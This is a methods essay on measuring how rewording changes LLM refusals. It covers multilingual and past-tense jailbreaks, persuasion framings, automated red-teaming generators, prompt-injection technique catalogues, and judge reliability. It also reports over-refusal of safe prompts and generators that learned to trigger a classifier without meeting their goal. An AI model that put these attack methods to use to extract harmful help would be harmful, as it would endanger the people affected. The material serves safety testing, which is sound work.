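Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 0.6 percent of the requests in English, 4.3 percent in languages with a lot of text on the web, such as Chinese, and 14.9 percent in languages with little, such as Bengali. GPT-4's rates were 1.0, 3.6 and 10.2 percent. The share of requests that got an unsafe reply in at least one language was 44.8 percent for ChatGPT and 27.3 percent for GPT-4.

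Translation alone seems less effective at getting newer models to answer harmful requests. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 in English and four African languages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful replies to more than 10 percent of single requests in any language, reaching 17.4 percent in isiZulu. Language had no statistically significant effect on whether a reply was harmful. But the test used only 47 requests, chosen because software translated them unusually well, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

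The improvement is also smaller than Marx and Dunaiski suggest. They compare their results with an 83 percent rate for Swahili in the 2023 study. But the averages that Deng and colleagues report in that study imply a rate of at most 17 percent for plain Swahili requests to ChatGPT, so the 83 percent must come from the study's other experiment, in which they added a published jailbreak prompt to each request.

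Marx and Dunaiski also had native speakers correct the translations and continue the conversations themselves, which raised the average success rate from 60 to 76 percent. Much of the rise probably came from the speakers adapting to what the model had just written, although Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. In English, where nothing needed translating, the rate still rose from 73 to 88 percent, a larger increase than in three of the four African languages. Native speakers are still worth employing because they notice when a translation no longer makes the same request.

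A grid for a product with users around the world should include at least one widely used language, one with little text on the web, and sentences that mix languages, such as the mixed Chinese and English ones in Zhou and colleagues' work. The languages should be ones the product's users speak.

### Purpose, length and conversation

The five kinds of persuasion in *SORRY-Bench* include claims of expert support and misrepresentation of the user's purpose. They raised the share of requests GPT-4o helped with from 30 percent to between 82 and 95 percent, far more than any change of style or spelling in the same test. But these are cases of reframing, so some of the extra help may have been appropriate. The effect also depends on the claim. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that appeals to legal authority can increase refusals. A grid should therefore include a plausible purpose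 that the model can't check, and the results should be kept separate from those for ordinary rewording.

Similarly, half of AILuminate's prompts come from a persona with relevant skills and half from one without. The contrast is useful because a skilled person may ask a shorter, more technical question and may be able to do more with a partial answer.

Evidence on the effect of prompt length is limited outside the Aithos Foundation's insider-trading scenarios. Making a prompt longer usually means adding details, which may themselves change the answer. A tester can isolate the effect of length by adding the same neutral text, such as a description of the user's day, to both the prompt and the matching harmless prompt.

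Earlier turns in a conversation may also affect whether a model refuses. With the software translations, Marx and Dunaiski got harmful replies in 53 to 84 percent of English conversations with several turns, depending on the model, but rarely from single English requests. The earlier turns may not explain the whole difference, because the conversations came from a collection of successful jailbreaks, while the single requests came from the dataset of Deng and colleagues. A cleaner test would put the same request at the start of one conversation and after several harmless turns in another.

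### The system prompt

A system prompt can make a model refuse more harmful requests in two ways. It can make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it can make the model refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with the measure *d′* that Gondil used for predictions. Here the hit rate is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe requests that it refuses. A higher *d′* means that refusals distinguish better between the two. The general willingness to refuse is

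c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

where *z* is the same function as in *d′*. A lower *c* means more refusals of both kinds.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote system prompts with eight priorities, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification, each at three levels of detail. They tested 13 models, ten of them on 850 requests from HarmBench and XSTest. Average *c* was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusal and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. Differences in *d′* were small and inconsistent. More detailed instructions also lowered *c*, from 0.51 to 0.36, while *d′* stayed at about 2.4.

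If a model has a *d′* of 2.4 and a *c* of 0.55, it refuses 74 percent of unsafe requests and 4 percent of safe ones. Lowering *c* to 0.30 raises these rates to about 82 and 7 percent. A test with only unsafe requests would show an 8-point improvement in safety but would not show the increase in false refusals. To refuse 82 percent of unsafe requests and only 4 percent of safe ones, the model would need a *d′* of about 2.65.

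This agrees with what Röttger and colleagues saw when they added a safety prompt to an early Mistral model. Unsafe replies became less common, but full refusals of safe prompts rose from 0.8 to 9.6 percent.

The newer study is less informative about the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the 13 models, but because of the cost, each was tested on only 28 to 30 requests from *XSTest*. The labels are also rough. A small Llama model assigned them from the replies alone, and one person who checked 105 labels for the three frontier models agreed with 69 percent of them. The study counted only outright refusals as hits, so offering a safe alternative to a harmful request counted as a miss.

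A test of wordings should hold the system prompt constant, preferably using the product's own, and then repeat a few columns with a different prompt. Testers can also calculate *d′* and *c* for each column of the grid. If slang makes a model answer more harmful requests and more harmless twins, it has mainly raised *c*. If it makes the model answer more of the harmful requests but no more of the twins, *d′* has fallen, meaning the model has become worse at telling the two apart.

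### Where the prompts come from

Public benchmarks are cheap and let people compare models, but they have the gaps and fixed wordings already described. People who write new prompts bring knowledge that benchmark authors may lack, but they tend to return to the attacks they know. To counter this, Weidinger and colleagues gave each of their 225 red-teamers instructions with up to five parts: the rule to break, how hard to push, a use case such as looking up information, a topic of their choice, and sometimes a demographic group to target. Combining these parts at random spread the attempts across the possible combinations without dictating the wording.

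For hate speech and stereotypes, members of the targeted group wrote half of the attacks on that group. Weidinger and colleagues expected them to know the tropes that malicious users would use. Medical professionals and fact-checkers judged the conversations in their own fields. A tester could also ask such experts to write requests, since they know which details make an answer dangerous and how people in the field phrase things.

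Real user traffic differs greatly from red teaming. Weidinger and colleagues sorted several sets of conversations by topic, including Ganguli and colleagues' red-teaming set and a set that real users had flagged for undesired behaviour. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21 percent of the red-teaming set and 0.4 percent of the flagged set, while advice and recommendations made up 0.5 percent of the red-teaming set and 30 percent of the flagged set. Flagged conversations are a biased sample, though, because a user who wanted harmful help and got it has little reason to flag the conversation.

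Even an unbiased sample of traffic would contain few requests near the refusal boundary. Cui and colleagues note that randomly chosen natural prompts produce very few refusals. A deliberately difficult set is therefore better for finding problems, while a traffic sample is the right source for estimating how often users run into them. A rate calculated from a mix of the two doesn't accurately describe either set.

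Traffic also raises privacy problems, because people tell chatbots about their health, families and employers. Removing names may not be enough if the remaining details identify someone. It's better to replace the identifying details and leave the rest of the sentence alone than to have staff rewrite the prompts. A tidy rewrite loses the spelling, slang and odd ordering that make real prompts useful for this kind of test.

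A model may also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Benchmark requests are often short commands without context, while real users may include a half-finished email or an irrelevant complaint. Testers can add such context to both the harmful request and its twin, use the product's real system prompt, and compare the results with those from the bare commands. A difference would show that the bare commands don't reliably predict how the model behaves in use. It wouldn't prove that the model had recognised the test, since context can matter for other reasons.

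Some of the prompts should stay unpublished, because models can come to treat published ones as special cases, as the Aithos results suggest. A few types of variant should stay secret too, because developers can train models against whole types of wording, as the past-tense experiment showed.

Testers also need to update their prompts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried suffixes of the kind that Zou and colleagues had found in 2023, and these worked on 47 percent of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1 percent with GPT-4o. Past-tense rewording, scored by the same judge, worked on 65 percent with GPT-4o. A test that relied on the older attack would have made GPT-4o look almost immune. Changing the prompts can itself raise or lower scores, so testers should run both the old and the new model on each new set of prompts.

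### A grid for one category

Suppose a company wants to test whether its assistant will help with consumer fraud. It writes one harmful request for each combination of four kinds of output (an explanation, a message, a plan and a piece of code) and three levels of severity, which makes 12. It then pairs each request with a harmless twin. A borderline request might be "Why do fake invoices fool people?", and its twin might be "How does a firm check that an invoice is genuine?"

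Testing every combination of wordings would be wasteful. Even with two settings for each of nine dimensions (synonyms and syntax, tense, style, spelling and dialect, language, purpose, length, conversation, and system prompt), each request would have 512 versions, and 24 requests with five replies per version would need 61,440 replies. The grid below changes one thing at a time. Each cell gives the number of replies, at five per prompt, or ten for the plain wording because it also supplies the noise floor. The number of replies a test needs depends on the size of the effect it is meant to detect.

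| Wording | Texts per request | Borderline (4 requests) | Likely harmful (4) | Clearly harmful (4) | Harmless twins (12) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 240 |
| Synonyms; new syntax | 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 240 |
| Past tense | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| Slang; verse | 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 240 |
| Misspellings; dialect | 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 240 |
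| Common language; rare language; mixture | 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 | 360 |
| Stated purpose; role | 2 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 240 |
| Neutral text added | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| After five harmless turns | 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
| Second system prompt, with the plain command, synonyms and new syntax | 3 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 | 360 |
| **Total** | **18** | **380** | **380** | **380** | **1,140** | **2,280** |

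The conversation row assumes that the company writes the earlier turns in advance, including the assistant's side. If the target model has to answer those turns itself, that row needs 720 replies instead of 120. The grid also leaves out combinations, such as slang with a stated purpose. Models sometimes resist each of two changes alone but fail when they are combined, so the company should test a few combinations once it knows which single changes matter.

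Labelling the replies is cheap. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o label 440 replies with step-by-step reasoning, which took about 20 minutes and cost about $3. At that rate, 2,280 replies would take under two hours and cost about $16. A small model fine-tuned as a judge would need about a minute. Covering all 44 categories of *SORRY-Bench* in the same way would take about 100,000 replies.

The larger demand is on people's time. The grid contains 336 different user texts besides the plain commands, and somebody has to check that each still makes the same request. At two minutes per text, checking one category takes about 11 hours, and some of that work has to be done by people who read the other languages.

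## Producing many variants that keep the meaning

The fraud grid needs 336 texts besides the plain commands, and similar grids for all 44 categories of *SORRY-Bench* would need almost 15,000. Few testers can pay people to write that many, so most use software for at least part of the work. Every way of producing variants has a typical fault, and some of these faults look just like an effect of wording in the results.

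| Method | Cost | Typical fault | How the fault shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Minutes of paid time per text | Writers fall back on a few habits | One writer's texts share an opening or a structure |
| Templates | Minutes once, then almost nothing | The template's length or tone affects the reply | Results change when somebody paraphrases the template |
| Machine translation there and back | Under a cent per text | Near copies, or lost meaning | Very high or very low similarity to the original |
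| A model asked to paraphrase | Under a cent per text | It refuses, softens the request or drops details | Apologies among the variants, and gaps where the worst requests should be |
| A model trained to find failures | Hours or days of computing, plus expert time | It repeats one success or changes the request | One word or device appears in most of the successes |

People write the most natural variants, but they are slow. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods, each given the same query budget, on the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Experts working by hand found 12 confirmed failures, attack templates found 18, and a trained generator found 23. The paper's own search program, which had to vary its prompts and cover six categories of failure, found 47. The categories were failures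 such as data theft and tool misuse, so the ranking may not hold for refusals. The comparison also leaves out the experts' time, which would make manual testing look even less efficient.

A template wraps every request in the same words and leaves the request itself intact, but the length and tone of those added words can also affect refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* compared its prefixes with paraphrases of similar length and style, using 200 requests. For Llama, the two versions of the lawyer's prefix led to 11 and 12 refusals. For Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, paraphrasing the prefix raised refusals from 34 to 57. All these counts were far above the level without a prefix, so the claim of authority had an effect, but the size of that effect depended on the wording. A tester can measure this variation by writing two or three versions of each template.

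Translation software can't be instructed to make particular changes, such as using slang or a different tense. The result also depends on the intermediate language. Translating a sentence into a close relative of English and back may produce nearly the same sentence, which is a reason to prefer distant languages, as Zhou and colleagues did. When a text failed their quality checks, they flagged it for manual review instead of letting the program silently substitute another.

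Training a generator takes the most computing time and is rarely worth it for an ordinary test of paraphrases. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) estimate that one recent attack generator would take at least 78 hours of GPU time to train on their hardware.

### When the rewriting model refuses

The obvious method is to ask a chat model for paraphrases, because the model is cheap to run and can follow instructions about style. But a model with safety training may treat a harmful sentence as a request to itself instead of text to rewrite. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes this problem in a system that paraphrases incoming text as a defence. The paraphrasing model may refuse, and the system then passes on the refusal as if it were the paraphrase. Weaker models may also lose details of complicated prompts.

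A softened paraphrase is harder to spot than an outright refusal because it is still a fluent sentence on the right subject. For example, "How do thieves pick pockets?" might become "Why is pickpocketing common in tourist areas?" The target model is right to answer the softened question, but the tester may wrongly record a safeguard failure. A paraphrase can also state openly what the original disguised, which makes the target model more likely to refuse.

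Missing variants also distort the averages. Suppose a test has 60 blatant requests, all of which the target model refuses, and 40 borderline ones, 10 of which get an unsafe reply. The unsafe rate for the original wording is 10 percent. Now suppose the paraphrasing model declines to rewrite 30 of the blatant requests. Even if the target model treats every paraphrase exactly like its original, the unsafe rate for paraphrases is 10 out of 70, or about 14 percent. The target model appears less safe on paraphrases only because the mix of requests changed.

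In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) avoided the problem by starting from a model without safety guardrails, which they considered important because a guarded model may refuse to do red teaming. Most outside testers can't get a leading model without guardrails, but they can use translation software or an open model with lighter safety training, and have people write any variants still missing. In any case, they should count the rewriting model's refusals, broken down by the severity of the request.

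### Checking that the meaning held

The tester should finalize all the variants before sending any to a target model. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to keep adjusting a text until the model answers, and would then be searching for a wording that works instead of testing the effect of rewording. Every model should get the same texts, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues, so that a difference between paraphrases isn't mistaken for a difference between models.

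A program can do the first round of checking. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) describes rules for a collection of about 10,000 harmless prompts and their rewordings. The program turns the original and the variant into embeddings, lists of numbers that roughly represent what each text is about. It then compares the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and the variant must score at least 0.60. Their character overlap must be no more than 90 percent, to exclude cosmetic edits. A combination of three moderation programs must also give the variant a risk score between 0.30 and 0.70.

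These rules remove copies and off-topic texts, but an embedding is a weak test of what somebody wants. "How do I stop my dog biting people?" and "How do I get my dog to bite people?" share a topic and most of their words, so they would very likely pass a threshold of 0.60.

So a judge, either a person or a model, has to compare each remaining variant with its original. The judge shouldn't see the target model's reply, since a harmful answer makes the question seem harmful too. It also shouldn't be the model that wrote the variants. The judge can check whether a full answer to the original would satisfy someone who asked the variant, and whether a full answer to the variant would satisfy someone who asked the original. A softened request usually fails only the second check. For example, if the original asks for detailed instructions and the variant asks a general question, the instructions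 would satisfy both people, but a general answer would satisfy only the person who asked the variant.

The judge needs testing as well. The simplest way is to include some pairs in which a person has deliberately changed the meaning, slightly in some and greatly in others, and count how many the judge flags.

The tester can discard a variant whose meaning changed because of a mistranslation. If a variant has become milder or more specific, it may be worth labeling and keeping, because users do ask such questions. The tester then repeats the whole analysis on the variants that passed the meaning check. This made little difference to the results of Zhou and colleagues.

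That second analysis needs to compare each variant's rate with the canonical rate for the same retained requests. Otherwise the mix of requests changes again, as it did when the paraphrasing model refused. Dropping variants also leaves some requests with fewer wordings, so part of any fall in the union rate comes from having fewer tries.

### Why a generator rewarded for success repeats itself

A generator that learns from its successes raises a different problem, because its prompts can become repetitive. In the study by Perez and colleagues, the most successful generator ended up putting the word "invisible" into most of its questions. This follows from the reward. Suppose one prompt succeeds 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent. A generator that alternates between them succeeds 85 percent of the time, while one that always writes the first succeeds 90 percent. Training for the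 highest average success rate therefore makes the first prompt more likely until the generator produces little else.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, add that nothing in this reward distinguishes a new prompt from one the generator has already written a thousand times. Even a generator that stays somewhat random can keep cycling through the same few successes. They changed the reward to

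R(y) − β · KL − λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x)

Here R(y) is a classifier's score for how toxic the reply *y* is. KL is the divergence between the generator and the model it started from, which Perez and colleagues also used as a penalty. The generator writes prompt *x* with probability π(x), so the third term is larger for prompts it rarely writes. The last two terms reward novelty. B₁ is the negative of Self-BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, calculated against all the prompts written so far in training. B₂ does the same with the cosine similarity of embeddings. The weights β and λ set how much each part counts.

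Hong and colleagues tried this with GPT-2, a very small model, as the generator. When the task was to continue film reviews, the prompts became much more varied and succeeded about as often as before. Against two models trained to follow instructions, they also succeeded more often. The researchers suspect that effective prompts were harder to find for these models, so continued searching helped. Simpler methods added less variety. A higher sampling temperature helped somewhat, and the term for randomness had little effect by itself.

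The researchers also report 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from a chat version of Llama 2, for which Meta had reported no toxic replies on a standard set of prompts. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the search had at least partly found mistakes in the classifier. Two of the replies they print are silly but hardly toxic. The classifier gave a 94 percent probability of being toxic to one that tells the user that, as a language model, the user can't become a doctor. It gave 85 percent to another that denies a child can do anything for a parent.

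### Rewarding success and variety together

Beutel and colleagues divided the job in two. A language model first wrote a large and varied list of goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for a grader, such as whether the reply explains a particular crime in detail. They then trained a generator to write attacks for these goals, with several attempts at each. The reward was a product:

R = R(success) × R(example) × R(style) × R(length)

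The success score averages the scores from the goal's own grader and OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The example score applies only to the first attempt and is higher when the attack is closer to a sample attack for that goal. The style score applies to later attempts and equals 1 minus the attack's similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. The length score penalises long attacks.

Multiplying the scores has an advantage over adding them because a score near zero in one factor keeps the product low. When the scores are added, a large bonus for novelty can make up for complete failure, and Hong and colleagues say they had to tune the weights to keep novelty from dominating.

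Embeddings mostly reflect subject matter, so two attacks about different crimes get different embeddings even if they use the same technique. To compute the style score, Beutel and colleagues find the directions in which the goals' embeddings vary and subtract the component along those directions from each attack's embedding. The remainder should represent the attack's method more than its goal.

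The table gives their results against GPT-4 Turbo for 654 goals that the generator hadn't seen in training. Higher numbers mean more variety.

| Generator | Overall variety | Variety of style | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96 |
| Novelty reward of Hong and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69 |
| Goal-specific reward, one attempt | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89 |
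| Several attempts, overall variety rewarded | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86 |
| Several attempts, style variety rewarded | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79 |

The full method's success rate was 17 points lower, but it produced much more variety, which is a good trade for someone who wants to find different failures. The comparison with Hong and colleagues' reward is unreliable because that reward's success rate varied by plus or minus 42 points over three training runs.

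A bigger difficulty for a test of wording is that the table counts an attack as successful if the moderation classifier flagged the reply. Beutel and colleagues also checked how often the reply met the goal's own criterion, and found that it did for 15 percent of attacks from the version trained on single attempts and only 3 percent from the versions trained on several. The generators had mostly learned to get something objectionable out of the model, whether or not it was what the goal asked for. Many of the attacks would probably fail a meaning check, so they aren't useful variants of the original requests. In a separate experiment on planted instructions, where the goal's own grader was the only measure of success, the same three methods succeeded 32 to 42 percent of the time. A tester who wants a trained generator to keep to the original request should reward it only when the reply fulfills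 that request.

### Superficial variety

The measured distance between two texts can increase even when the request stays the same. For example, "Give me a bread recipe. Our cat sleeps all day." and "Give me a bread recipe. Monday was cold and wet." make the same request, but they share only five of their 15 distinct words, an overlap of one third. Beutel and colleagues penalised length because their generators added arbitrary text that made the outputs look more varied.

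Variety scores based on embeddings are only slightly more reliable than those based on word counts. Hong and colleagues' reward included both kinds of measure, but when Beutel and colleagues used it in their own experiment, they found the resulting attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". A tester who relies on a variety score should also read a few dozen of the scored prompts.

### Counting techniques

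Another way to measure variety is to list the existing techniques and count how many a test has tried, or has found failures with. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) provides such a list, called PIAtlas, for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI application reads. PIAtlas sorts texts by how they are built, regardless of what they ask for. Its six classes differ in which part of the text is manipulated, such as its apparent source or the reason it gives for complying. The version used in *AUTOPI* divides these classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the usual benchmarks for AI agents cover only two to four of the six classes.

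A simple inequality explains why such gaps matter. Let R(c) be the share of test cases in which the model holds out against a determined attacker who may use only techniques from class *c*. If C is the set of all classes and S the set that a test includes, then

min R(c) over S ≥ min R(c) over C

If a test leaves out the class of rewording that a model handles worst, the worst result it reports will be too optimistic. Suppose a model keeps refusing in 95 percent of cases when requests are paraphrased, 90 percent when they are put in slang and 60 percent when they are put in verse. A test without verse would report 90 percent as the worst result. Leaving out either of the other classes wouldn't change the worst result.

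Even the minimum over all classes can be too optimistic when a person can switch between them, just as the union rate can exceed the rate for the worst single wording.

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI to cover techniques systematically. It writes one attack for each sub-technique and reworks those that fail. They compared it with other attack programs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The most successful rival, trained by reinforcement learning, succeeded in about twice as many cases as AutoPI. But its successful attacks used only 21 of the 34 techniques, compared with 31 for AutoPI, and more than 99 percent of those attacks relied at least partly on a claim of authority. When AutoPI only reworked one good starting text instead of going through the list, it succeeded in 67 percent of cases, up from 43 percent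 with the same number of attempts, but used only 20 techniques.

The comparison somewhat favours AutoPI because it writes its attacks from the same list used to measure their variety. To check for this bias, Damianakis and Psounis also measured variety with embeddings, which don't depend on the list. By that measure, AutoPI's attacks were the most varied on the cases that the standard starting text couldn't break, but one rival equalled or beat them over all cases. Comparing the same number of successes from each program also shrank AutoPI's lead, to 22.9 techniques against 20.4 for the next best.

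Google's ASPIRE, another program for finding prompt injections, shows more clearly that a higher success rate can come with narrower coverage. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026) ran it in three ways in *ASPIRE*. When it only developed promising attacks identified before testing began, 45.5 percent of its tests succeeded, and it found 24 distinct failures. When it only explored new possibilities, 40.0 percent succeeded, but it found 81. When it did both, 52.4 percent succeeded, and it found 96. Choosing between the first two by success rate would therefore favor the one that found less than a third as many failures. That version unsurprisingly covered less, since it could work only with its initial ideas. A distinct failure here is a combination of harmful result, method and place where the text was planted, so several failures can share a method.

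The same split appears when ASPIRE tests defences, where the success rate and the count of distinct failures favour different ones. PI-Guard lowered the success rate from 52.4 to 42.0 percent, while MELON lowered it only to 51.0. But Damianakis and Psounis report that MELON removed more of the distinct failures, 18.8 percent compared with 12.5 percent for PI-Guard.

All these figures come from tests of planted instructions, where an agent fails by obeying a stranger's text that it reads. In a refusal test, the user makes the request openly and the model fails by helping. The reasoning about coverage applies to both kinds of test, but the rates don't apply to refusals. For refusals, the columns of a wording grid can serve as the classes. Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method for attacks on refusals, similarly looks for a successful attack for every combination of harm type and style.

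### Fixed prompts and testers that adapt

A fixed set of prompts is the right tool for comparing models or measuring the effect of a wording, but it saturates as models improve. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, describe the problem with the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the chance that a model passes an item depends on its ability θ and the item's difficulty β:

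P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(β − θ))

On an easy item with difficulty −1, two models with abilities 4 and 5 would pass 99.3 and 99.8 percent of the time, and telling them apart would take thousands of replies. On an item with difficulty 4.5, they would pass 38 and 62 percent of the time.

An adaptive tester changes its next prompt based on the last reply, so it can find failures that nobody thought to put in a fixed set. On AgentDojo, the standard starting text broke 10.4 percent of cases for Qwen3.6-35B, and the best adaptive attacker broke 84.1 percent. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the standard text broke 4 of 97 cases and the best adaptive attacker broke only 6. A fixed set can therefore understate one model's weakness far more than another's.

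An adaptive tester can't measure the effect of wording, because it picks each text based on the model's earlier responses and usually changes several things at once. Its success rate also depends on its budget and on how much it is allowed to change. In He and colleagues' experiments, other attack programs succeeded in at most 0.7 percent of tests, but they could only rewrite the planted text. ASPIRE could also choose the harmful goal and write the user's question, which let it search for easier cases.

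Wang and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. They ran a bank of prompts 40 times each on nine reference models to estimate every prompt's difficulty. They first test a new model on prompts from this bank. If these are all too easy or too hard, a search program looks for prompts that the model passes about half the time, which are then run on the nine reference models to place them on the same difficulty scale. This extends the range of difficulty while keeping models comparable. The method assumes that if one prompt is harder than another for one model, it is harder for all models, apart from chance. That is doubtful when prompts differ in wording, since a translation into Chinese had opposite effects on GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

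Testers with fewer resources can alternate between a fixed grid and an adaptive tester. They run the grid, let the adaptive tester look for what it missed, and then freeze the texts found, check that they keep the original meaning, and send them to every model. Texts found by searching one model will tend to make that model look worse than the others, because the search kept only texts that worked on it. For a fair comparison, the frozen set should include equal numbers of texts found on each model, or only texts found on models outside the comparison.

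## Scoring the replies and separating wording from chance

The fraud grid produces 2,280 replies, and each one needs a label. When two wordings of a request get different labels, the wording may be the cause, but the judge may also have mislabeled a reply, or the model may have replied differently by chance. The tester has to measure the judge's mistakes and the chance variation before attributing any difference to wording.

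### Refusing and helping

Whether a model refused and whether it gave usable help are separate questions. If a user asks for a fake invoice and the model explains why invoices have numbers, it hasn't refused, but it has given a fraudster nothing to use. A reply can also say it is refusing and then give the help anyway. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, built a test reply that begins "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and continues with the tweets the user wanted, which claim that chemtrails are real.

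A scoring scheme needs a rule for replies that both refuse and help. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) counts any reply that gives usable harmful help as harmful, even if it starts with an apology. Replies that only repeat themselves and replies too unclear to classify get their own labels. They stay in the total, so the refusal rate and the harmful rate need not add up to 100 percent. A tester who subtracts one rate from 100 to get the other will misclassify all of these replies.

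Labelling invalid replies separately matters most for wordings that the model handles badly. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used Claude Haiku 4.5 to label replies from a small Llama model in ten languages. Claude labelled 71 of the 315 Swahili replies invalid, but none of the 315 English ones. Counting the invalid replies as refusals would overstate the model's safety in Swahili, and counting them as help would understate it.

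Replies that a filter blocked also need their own label. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals that the model writes from blocks by a classifier on the input or a filter on the output. On the hard, harmless prompts from *OR-Bench*, the provider's classifier blocked 17.4 percent of requests to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2 percent. The classifier therefore caused nearly three quarters of the apparent over-refusals by the model.

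Some studies replace yes-or-no labels with a scale. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had people rate 1,250 prompts and the replies to them from 0 (safe) to 3 (high severity). The reply was less severe than the prompt in 61 percent of pairs, equally severe in 36 percent and more severe in 3 percent.

The 36 percent of replies that were as severe as their prompts overstates the problem, because 396 of the prompts were safe and no reply can be less severe than a safe prompt. The published counts imply that 364 of the 447 equal pairs were a safe prompt with a safe reply. Among the 854 harmful prompts, the reply was less severe than the prompt 89 percent of the time.

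The labelling was fairly careful. Annotators rated prompts and replies independently, and two of them rated 571 of the pairs and settled their disagreements with two more reviewers. But the annotators also wrote the prompts, to fill every category and severity level, so the percentages don't describe ordinary use. GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 received different prompts, so their results can't be compared directly. A higher severity rating also doesn't mean that a reply gives more usable help. One prompt stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and the reply described how it crushed fingers, much as an encyclopedia would. The study counts this as a rise of two severity levels.

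Each prompt had one wording and one reply, so the study can't show how wording or chance affects replies. Its method is still useful for testing wordings, because if people rate the severity of every variant as well as every reply, the tester can see whether an indirect question got a mild answer because the question itself was milder.

### Rules, classifiers, general models and people

The simplest judge is a rule that searches for stock phrases such as "I can't help". Such a rule works when refusals are worded alike. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), 87 of the 91 refusals by a small Qwen model at temperature zero began with the same four words. At temperature 2, 43 percent of replies to the prompts it had refused departed from that opening within four tokens, and about half of those matched no known refusal phrase. The rule would count these unmatched replies as compliance, even where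 the model had refused in other words.

Rule-based judges can also miss almost all harm. Zhou and colleagues tried one alongside their main judge, and it labelled under 1 percent of replies unsafe. The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of two models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that a rule-based judge scored as successful on 24 percent of requests with Claude Haiku and 40 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64 and 36 percent.

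Trained classifiers are fast and give consistent results, but they apply the definition of harm they learned in training, which may not match the tester's. Their quality also varies a lot. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) compared four of them on 100 replies, half of them labelled harmful by people. WildGuard missed 2 percent of the harmful replies and ShieldGemma missed 50 percent.

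A general model is the usual choice because it can apply whatever definition the tester writes into its instructions, known as a rubric. But a rubric doesn't guarantee good labels. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a rubric for four categories of harm. Its labels on replies were 93 percent accurate, but labelling everything safe would have been 97 percent accurate, because only 146 of the 5,000 labels should have been harmful. GPT-5 found 48 percent of the harmful cases, and only 23 percent of the cases it flagged were harmful. It did much better on prompts, finding 92 percent of harmful cases, with 82 percent of its flags correct. Many of its mistakes on replies involved educational explanations or alarming words in harmless contexts.

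Human labels are the standard for checking other judges, but people are slow, and they disagree with each other, as the crowdworker ratings collected by Ganguli and colleagues showed. Their labels are more dependable when two people label the replies separately, using written definitions, and then settle their differences. For most tests, it makes sense to have a general model or a good classifier label every reply and have people check the labels.

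### When the judge's errors depend on the wording

A judge whose mistakes vary with the wording is worse than one that makes the same mistakes on every wording, because the varying errors look like sensitivity to wording in the target model. A prompt in verse may get a reply in verse, and a Chinese prompt usually gets a Chinese reply. If the judge misses more harm in those replies, the tester will conclude that verse or Chinese makes the model safer.

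Eiras and colleagues tested the effect of style by having a language model rewrite the same 100 replies. A person's labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels almost perfectly, so the rewriting had not removed the harm. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies that each classifier missed.

| Classifier | Original | Bullet points | News style | Storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
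| HarmBench | 12 | 14 | 24 | 36 |
| ShieldGemma | 50 | 48 | 52 | 70 |
| LLaMA Guard | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| WildGuard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

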